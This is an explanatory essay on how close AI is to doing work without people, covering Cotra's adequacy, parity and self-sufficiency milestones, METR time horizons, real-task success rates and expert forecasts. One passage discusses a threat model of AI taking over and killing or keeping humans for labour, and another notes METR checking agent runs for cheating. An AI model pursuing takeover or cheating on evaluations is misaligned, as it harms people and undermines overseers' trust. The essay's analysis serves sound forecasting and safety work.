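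$$L_H = 1 - \frac{Y(0, M)}{Y(H, M)}, \qquad L_M = 1 - \frac{Y(H, 0)}{Y(H, M)}$$

Each loss compares full output with output in a different hypothetical world, so the losses need not add up to 100%. They do if people and machines work separately, as in a workshop where people make 60 chairs and a machine makes another 40. The sum is higher when people and machines need each other, as on a farm. It can also be lower, as when a mine has a motor pump and a crew with hand pumps, and either can keep it dry, so losing one of them doesn't reduce output.

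Adequacy means $L_H < 1$, parity means $L_M > L_H$, and supremacy means $L_H < 0$. People can still be very valuable at parity. A lab that would lose 60% of its progress without its people and 80% without its AI has reached parity but is far from the 25% threshold.

Cotra describes that threshold as somewhat beyond parity, though the definitions alone don't guarantee this. A lab that would lose 20% without people and only 10% without AI meets the 25% rule but not parity. To lose only 10% without AI, however, the lab would need people who could take over almost everything the AI does, which seems unlikely once the AI amounts to millions of researchers.

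Her example of supremacy is chess. A human can draw against a chess program by copying every move from another program, but the human adds nothing and still uses resources.

Adequacy is the easiest threshold to miss because the only direct test is to remove all the people and wait. No company would try this, since it would still destroy nearly all output when AI first becomes adequate. Cotra guessed in April 2026 that AI research hadn't reached adequacy, because agents left alone would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't certain, since tens of thousands of agents that write notes and give each other instructions might advance the field a little over several years, despite producing a lot of terrible code. A lab could leave its agents alone over a two-week holiday, but it wouldn't learn much if failures take longer to build up.

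### A robotaxi service without its staff

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but the company still needs people to support them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. The helpers don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car requests information when it is uncertain, and it can reject the advice it gets. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the helpers' role is somewhere between consultant and approver. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a specially trained team in the US also deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

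If only the remote helpers disappeared, most cars would presumably carry on for a while, so output wouldn't immediately fall to zero, and driving taken by itself might count as adequate. It's impossible to say how large the loss would be, because when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, asked Waymo and six other companies how often helpers step in, all seven refused to answer. Several companies said they often design their cars to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact a helper in time. Those cars would then be out of service, possibly until somebody came to get them.

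Waymo's robotaxis still depend on human workers. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) is an interview with a Waymo depot worker about the labor behind the service. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the interview, lists updating, cleaning and recovering the cars among the jobs that people do. It also describes July 4 in San Francisco, when fireworks and traffic jams disrupted the cars, and many ran out of battery and made the jams worse. With no staff at all, more and more of the fleet would end up dirty, stranded or out of power, and the service would probably stop within days or weeks.

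So the loss might be small after an hour and total after a month. Cotra's thresholds concern whether machines can keep producing, and by that standard the service as a whole hasn't reached adequacy. It hasn't reached parity either. Parity requires losing the AI to be worse than losing the humans, and here the losses would be equal, since the rides would also stop without the driving software.

The answer depends on how broadly we define the sector. If it includes every taxi in the city, most of which have human drivers, then losing Waymo's software would matter relatively little. If it includes building and repairing the cars, the service needs many more people than those at the depot.

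Supremacy would mean that the staff as a whole made the service worse. The Markey report cites a federal investigation's finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. This illustrates how staff could make the service worse, but a single mistake doesn't show that they do so overall.

### What self-sufficient AI requires

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone than AGI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. By her definition, a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry that support them, is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even after every human suddenly died.

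To avoid powering down, the machines would first need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power plants and data centers. The AI systems could begin to multiply by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. Over longer periods, they would need to find new materials and energy, deal with their own pollution, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to take science far beyond what humans know today.

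Knowledge that nobody has written down could be another obstacle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that AI companies would by then have trained their systems on this work, because automating it is profitable, or that the systems would be able to learn it by trial and error. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that chipmaking also depends on ores, logistics and thousands of components, so it's hard to separate the AI industry from the rest of the economy.

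Adequacy in AI production is the closest of Cotra's three thresholds to this milestone. She uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into making and running AI, from power plants to chip factories. Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy, because the AI population has to keep growing, not merely produce something.

Cotra chose the milestone partly because she is interested in whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed every human before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But she allows that AI might take over earlier and keep people around for physical work, so it isn't safe to wait until AI is self-sufficient before worrying.

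### Counting the people who are still needed

In the debate with Lee, Cotra suggested weaker versions of the milestone, based on how many people a population of AI systems would still need and how skilled those people would have to be. For example, the AI systems might need a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them, but no specialists from chip factories.

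Lee agreed that people could physically keep an AI-run society going in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped they would refuse. He disagreed with Cotra about how many people it would take. Cotra pictured millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the leftover jobs, as in today's most automated factories. Lee thought it would take at least millions of people, and perhaps hundreds of millions, because the leftover jobs are spread around the world. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a robot there can't finish a task, and someone has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the house. Even if robots did 99% of each job, the last 1% would require people in a huge number of places. Part of this disagreement is about how good robots will be, but Lee's point about geography applies to any robot that sometimes needs help.

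Counting the people still needed has practical advantages over a yes-or-no milestone. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are irreplaceable. The estimated number of people needed could fall gradually during that period, while the answer to the yes-or-no question would remain "no" or "unclear". She also thinks the weaker versions will be more directly relevant to policy.

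### Ability or deployment?

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability, an objection Cotra herself raised to using it as a measure of AI progress. Suppose an AI could run every part of the industry that sustains it, but people still build and maintain the power plants. If all the people died, the AI might not be able to build robots quickly enough to save the grid, though it might find another solution, so greater ability can partly make up for missing deployment. The same AI would be self-sufficient in a world with more robots. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a similar definition of AGI that, as Cotra describes it, depends only on capability.

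She replies that this dependence is "a feature rather than a bug". She expects that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers will race to let it, because this will be faster and cheaper. Anyone who thinks they won't has a real disagreement with her about the future of AI, and she wants the milestone to reveal such disagreements.

The reply suits her purpose, since an AI that could run a power plant but has no robots near it can't yet survive without us. It works less well for measuring how capable AI is. If AI isn't self-sufficient by 2036, we won't know from the milestone alone whether AI lacked the ability or people were slow to use it. Forecasters who care about the difference can give separate dates for capability and deployment. If Cotra is right about the race to automate, the two dates will be only a couple of years apart.

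## How much can AI systems do today without a person?

AI hasn't reached any of these milestones yet. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating Anthropic, a leading AI company, and found that people still direct its research, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

The best-known measure of how much AI can do alone is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% success completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours indicate the difficulty of the task rather than the AI's working time, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than the person.

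### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks METR relies on an expert's estimate instead.
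2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ is how steeply success falls with length, the curve is

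$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Nearly all the tasks involve software, and a computer can score every one. The people who attempt them are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The table shows some later values.

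| AI system | Date | Length of task at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row comes from a new, harder set of tasks that METR published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the work-week figure, presumably for 50% success, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

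Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

### Why the long values are unreliable

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the old set, so METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

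Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The November tasks are long enough to test current models, but their human times are mostly estimates too, because it's expensive to pay several experts to spend a week each on the same problem.

With so little data, the method of analysis also matters more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were systematically too fast or too slow by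 the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of people, and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The reanalysis suggests that the first objection matters more for the length of the time horizons than for how fast they grow. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would move the date of any given horizon by about five months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

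Doubling the time a task takes a human also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling adds equal difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. If this is right, the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 was less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and the gains since then are more impressive by comparison.

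Progress in 2026 was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she put only a 20% chance on more than about 40. METR reported a time horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, a month before the year ended.

### From half the time to nearly every time

An employer who wants to stop checking an AI's work needs much better than 50% success. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for converting between success rates. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional $h$ of length:

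$$P(t) = 0.5^{t/h}$$

Solving for the length at a chosen success rate gives

$$t = h \cdot \frac{\ln P}{\ln 0.5}$$

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is only 0.0145 of that horizon. An agent with a 16-hour 50% horizon would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. To succeed 99% of the time on eight-hour tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours would take just over five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling.

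Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon was about 3 hours, not the predicted 5. The gap could be larger, since 16 hours is a lower bound for its 50% horizon. The prediction is wrong because it assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some fairly short tasks are beyond a given agent, which lowers its success rate at every length.

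METR's curve allows for a slower decline. If it passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, $k$ is about 0.84 and the results look worse.

| Curve, starting from a 16-hour horizon | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success | 50% horizon needed for 99% success on an eight-hour task | Time to get there at four months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 5 hours | 14 minutes | 550 hours | 20 months |
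| METR's curve through both measured values | 3 hours | 4 minutes | 1,840 hours | 27 months |

A projection that starts from GPT-6 Astra's work-week figure needs about five fewer months of doubling, but Astra also came out about five months later. From either starting point, AI would reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks around the beginning of 2028 assuming a constant failure rate, or around the middle of 2028 using METR's curve.

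I wouldn't put much weight on the 99% figures, because nobody has measured that part of either curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in fifty had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR still expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon.

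The calculation also assumes that an agent gets one attempt and nobody catches its mistakes. A second agent could check the work and send it back, which would help a lot with code, because code can be tested by running it, and less with a business plan. The 99% standard may be too strict, since skilled people also fail some of METR's tasks.

More importantly, an agent that passed the 99% mark would be reliable at the kind of task METR tests, which is mostly self-contained software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though with less robust data. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from different levels. According to Epoch AI, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline numbers, so a five-hour horizon would shrink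 to a few minutes. At two doublings a year, closing a hundredfold gap would take more than three years.

### How agents do on real tasks at AI companies

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update, has these success rates:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
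| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50% point in October must have been around two hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The gap is nearly twentyfold, but much of it could come from how the two organizations count human time. METR measures how long newcomers take, and Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster.

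The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one, so newcomers' slowness can't explain all of the difference.

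The OpenAI data also fit the constant-failure model badly. In that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% on tasks of two to four hours should become 21% on tasks of four to eight hours. The actual figure was 35%, so length matters less than it would under that model. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists broader categories from the same data, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

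Naam argues that real-world ability is improving much more slowly than the charts imply. The OpenAI data seem to support him at 80% success, but I don't think they do at lower success rates. Success rose by 22 or 23 percentage points in both rows of the table, while doubling the length of a task lowers success by only 10 or 11 points. The gain is therefore equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. Agents are quickly getting better at long tasks they used to fail, but they still fail many short ones.

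Both readings depend on OpenAI's estimates and on which tasks its researchers delegate. If the researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rates will understate the progress.

### Tests that are closer to whole jobs

GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.6 probably does better. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compare an AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. But each task comes with a clear request and the files to work from, so somebody has already decided what needs doing.

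Scores are lower on some newer tests that require an agent to carry out more of the process. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's September 2026 figures for GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

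The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data dashboards. The typical project took a person more than ten hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as missing parts or files that wouldn't open. By contrast, graders on GDPval, which tested similar models that same autumn, rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in nearly half of the comparisons. All of these models are older than GPT-5.2, so current agents would probably score well above 2.5% on the index.

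Vending-Bench, released in 2025 by Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI agents, tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going. The agent runs a vending machine in a simulation that covers months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. None of these tasks is hard. The best early models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some, for example by treating an order as delivered before it had arrived and never recovering. The failures didn't cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so running out of memory wasn't the obvious cause.

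Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and took customer requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. This was a 2025 model, and the shop was an unusually hard place to make money because customers enjoyed teasing it. Still, a test of separate tasks wouldn't reveal a mistake like giving away stock.

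METR has also compared agents with people on work that has no natural end. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent get the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend effort worth roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, the best two of six models gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the contest entry the agents started from was already highly optimized.

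### A researcher tries to hand over his job

In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher picked three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to do it well enough for him to use the result.

He first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing.

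Next, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data that he supplied. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was meant to cover. He gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, which solved some problems but created others. He concluded that it would be easier to start from scratch.

The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's own site, a dull job that takes him about two hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying and pasting. ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

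He gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026. He expected the chance to reach 50% in late 2027 or early 2028 for the website, mid-2028 for the copying, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. The website forecast assumed that AI would manage software tasks of about one day by the end of 2026. METR's November figure is several times that, so he may have been too pessimistic about the website, the task most like METR's.

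This is one person's judgment of three tasks, and someone who spent days setting up the agents would surely have got more out of them. Still, the agents were very bad at the copying, even though it needs the least skill from a person.

### Which abilities are missing?

A set task removes most of what makes a job difficult, because someone has already chosen the problem, collected the background and decided what a good answer looks like. Lee points out that in a real workplace, tasks depend on one another, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the work was any good.

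The way developers train models reinforces the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the successful attempts. This works well in coding and math, where a computer can check the answer. It works less well for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

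Memory within a task improved a lot in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules, which delete its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. The model was the same both times, so much of what looked like weak problem-solving was caused by the deletion. But the games are short and have fixed rules, so these scores don't show whether an AI system could do an employee's job, which requires remembering which of last year's decisions still matter.

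Learning on the job has changed less. A new employee who gets forty comments on an article will need fewer on the next one. A language model can save the comments as notes and reread them, but its network stays the same until the developer trains it further. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a 2026 interview with an OpenAI researcher, introduces this problem, called continual learning, as one of the big unsolved problems in AI. Longer memory may partly substitute for continual learning. Notes work well for facts and preferences, but it's less clear that they can replace practice for skills that are hard to put into words.

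Models are also still weak when the goal is unclear, though METR's November tests found some progress. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's research. The staff didn't consider any of the designs good enough to use, but Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

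Agents have become better at operating a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Current agents may well be able to do the copying task that earlier ones failed in February, but an agent that fails more than a quarter of OSWorld tasks still needs someone to watch it.

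AI systems still have trouble checking their own work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Such hidden mistakes are worse than an obvious failure because a person has to inspect everything to find them. More intelligence doesn't automatically help. In the December 2026 newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi describes OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as smarter than before but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

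METR's tests provide little evidence about some other abilities. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. None of the original tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent could have a very long time horizon and still be poor at negotiating with a supplier or staying within a budget.

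There are probably also gaps that nobody has noticed yet. The Epoch AI researcher gives the example of podcast interviews, for which his team prepares mostly by thinking up questions. If AI became better at writing the questions, the hard part would be understanding them well enough to ask good follow-ups during the recording. He expects more gaps like this to keep appearing, so he thinks AI could do all three of his tasks by early 2029 and still need a handful more years to take over his job.

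## What dates do researchers and forecasters give?

The Epoch AI researcher's forecast covered a single job. The largest source of forecasts about all work is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. In the October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

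These dates come from an average of the responses and may not match any one person's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Both dates moved earlier again, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

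| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some sources give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the forecast at 36.6 years, which from the summer of 2022 is early 2059.)

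For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew on. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a more balanced sample would have given earlier dates. The answers also predate all progress since December 2024, when the newest model in METR's data was o1, with a time horizon of 40 minutes.

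*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 2012–13 survey in which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. To qualify, machines needed only to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Researchers now give about the same date for a much harder milestone.

### Why do two similar questions get such different answers?

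HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap between their predicted dates in the 2023 survey looks like a framing effect, where the wording of a question changes people's answers. But respondents may have seen a real difference between the two events.

The 69-year gap comes from comparing two groups' answers; no respondent claimed that the events were 69 years apart. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants got the HLMI question (1,714 answers) and others got the FAOL question (774 answers). AI Impacts assigned topics at random, so the two groups probably held similar views. The best test of the gap would be to ask the same people both questions.

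Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this can explain only part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and got a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but only a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051. If the two events were the same and the gap came only from respondents allowing for wars and other disasters, they would have to expect a disaster to hold AI back in at least 60% of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by 2051. That is far too pessimistic to be the average view.

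The gap shrank from 104 years to 56 in about two and a half years, while the definitions stayed the same. That's odd if respondents think turning separate skills into a whole job takes decades of further research, which might also explain the gap. Some of the change could be noise, since the 2022 survey had only 738 respondents in total. The answers also don't look much like the result of a calculation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years.

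Wording also affected forecasts of the same event. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group's 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) and the second group's was 34 years away (2057). The headline year of 2047 combines the two. The second group usually gave probabilities for dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so much of its forecast for an event 93 years away, like FAOL in 2116, comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

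The gap therefore seems to come mostly from how the questions were framed, though the disruption clause probably adds to it. Quoting the HLMI date alone as what AI researchers expect is misleading for this reason. Adamczewski also combined the answers to both questions, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Some evidence supports the earlier date, however. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the 93-year one. But this estimate covers only the areas researchers have chosen to work on, and it ignores any acceleration.

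### Recent forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives newer forecasts, from April and May 2026. The institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

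The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts an earlier milestone that it calls the automated coder. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Brendan Halstead added his own forecast in the August update.

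| Forecaster | Event | Median | Date of forecast | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | April 2026 | AI develops as fast as is technically feasible (clarified in August) |
| Halstead | Automated coder | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030) | August 2026 | Same |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | April 2026 | Same |
| Besiroglu | Full automation of remote work | About 2040 | 2025 | None given |
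| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2042 | December 2024 | No major disruption to science |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | 2025 | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI in non-physical work | 2047 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in non-physical work | 2050 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
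| AI Impacts survey | FAOL | 2098 | December 2024 | None given |

The first three rows have the earliest dates mainly because they cover only one occupation, software engineering. A company could do without human programmers and still need people to choose its research, sell its products and run its offices.

The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. They therefore give roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not must be later.

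The rows are also not fully consistent. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it is harder to reach than AGI in non-physical work, yet its date is eight years earlier than the experts' date. The two groups contain different people, and the HLMI answers are more than a year older. The eight-year gap is larger than the gap between Erdil's date and either group's, so a difference of a few years between rows means little.

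Metaculus is not in the table because its forecast is partly about the start of the interval. Its question about the first general AI system requires the system to pass a Turing test, among other things.

### How the forecasts have moved

In a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave their median estimates for when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do remotely at the time. Kokotajlo said 4 years (2027), Cotra 13 (2036) and Erdil 40 (2063). By 2025 Erdil had moved his estimate up to about 2045, even though he was now forecasting the slightly harder milestone of AI being able to do all remote work.

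Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder alone was late 2029, and three months later it was mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 over the same three months. Both also brought their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks forward by about a year and a half.

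New data explain part of that shift. Recent models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut equals about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. So perhaps a third of the shift came from changing the target, though the exact share is uncertain because his model isn't a simple extrapolation.

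For the August update, the group added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2x, that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the uplift were now only 1.04x, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

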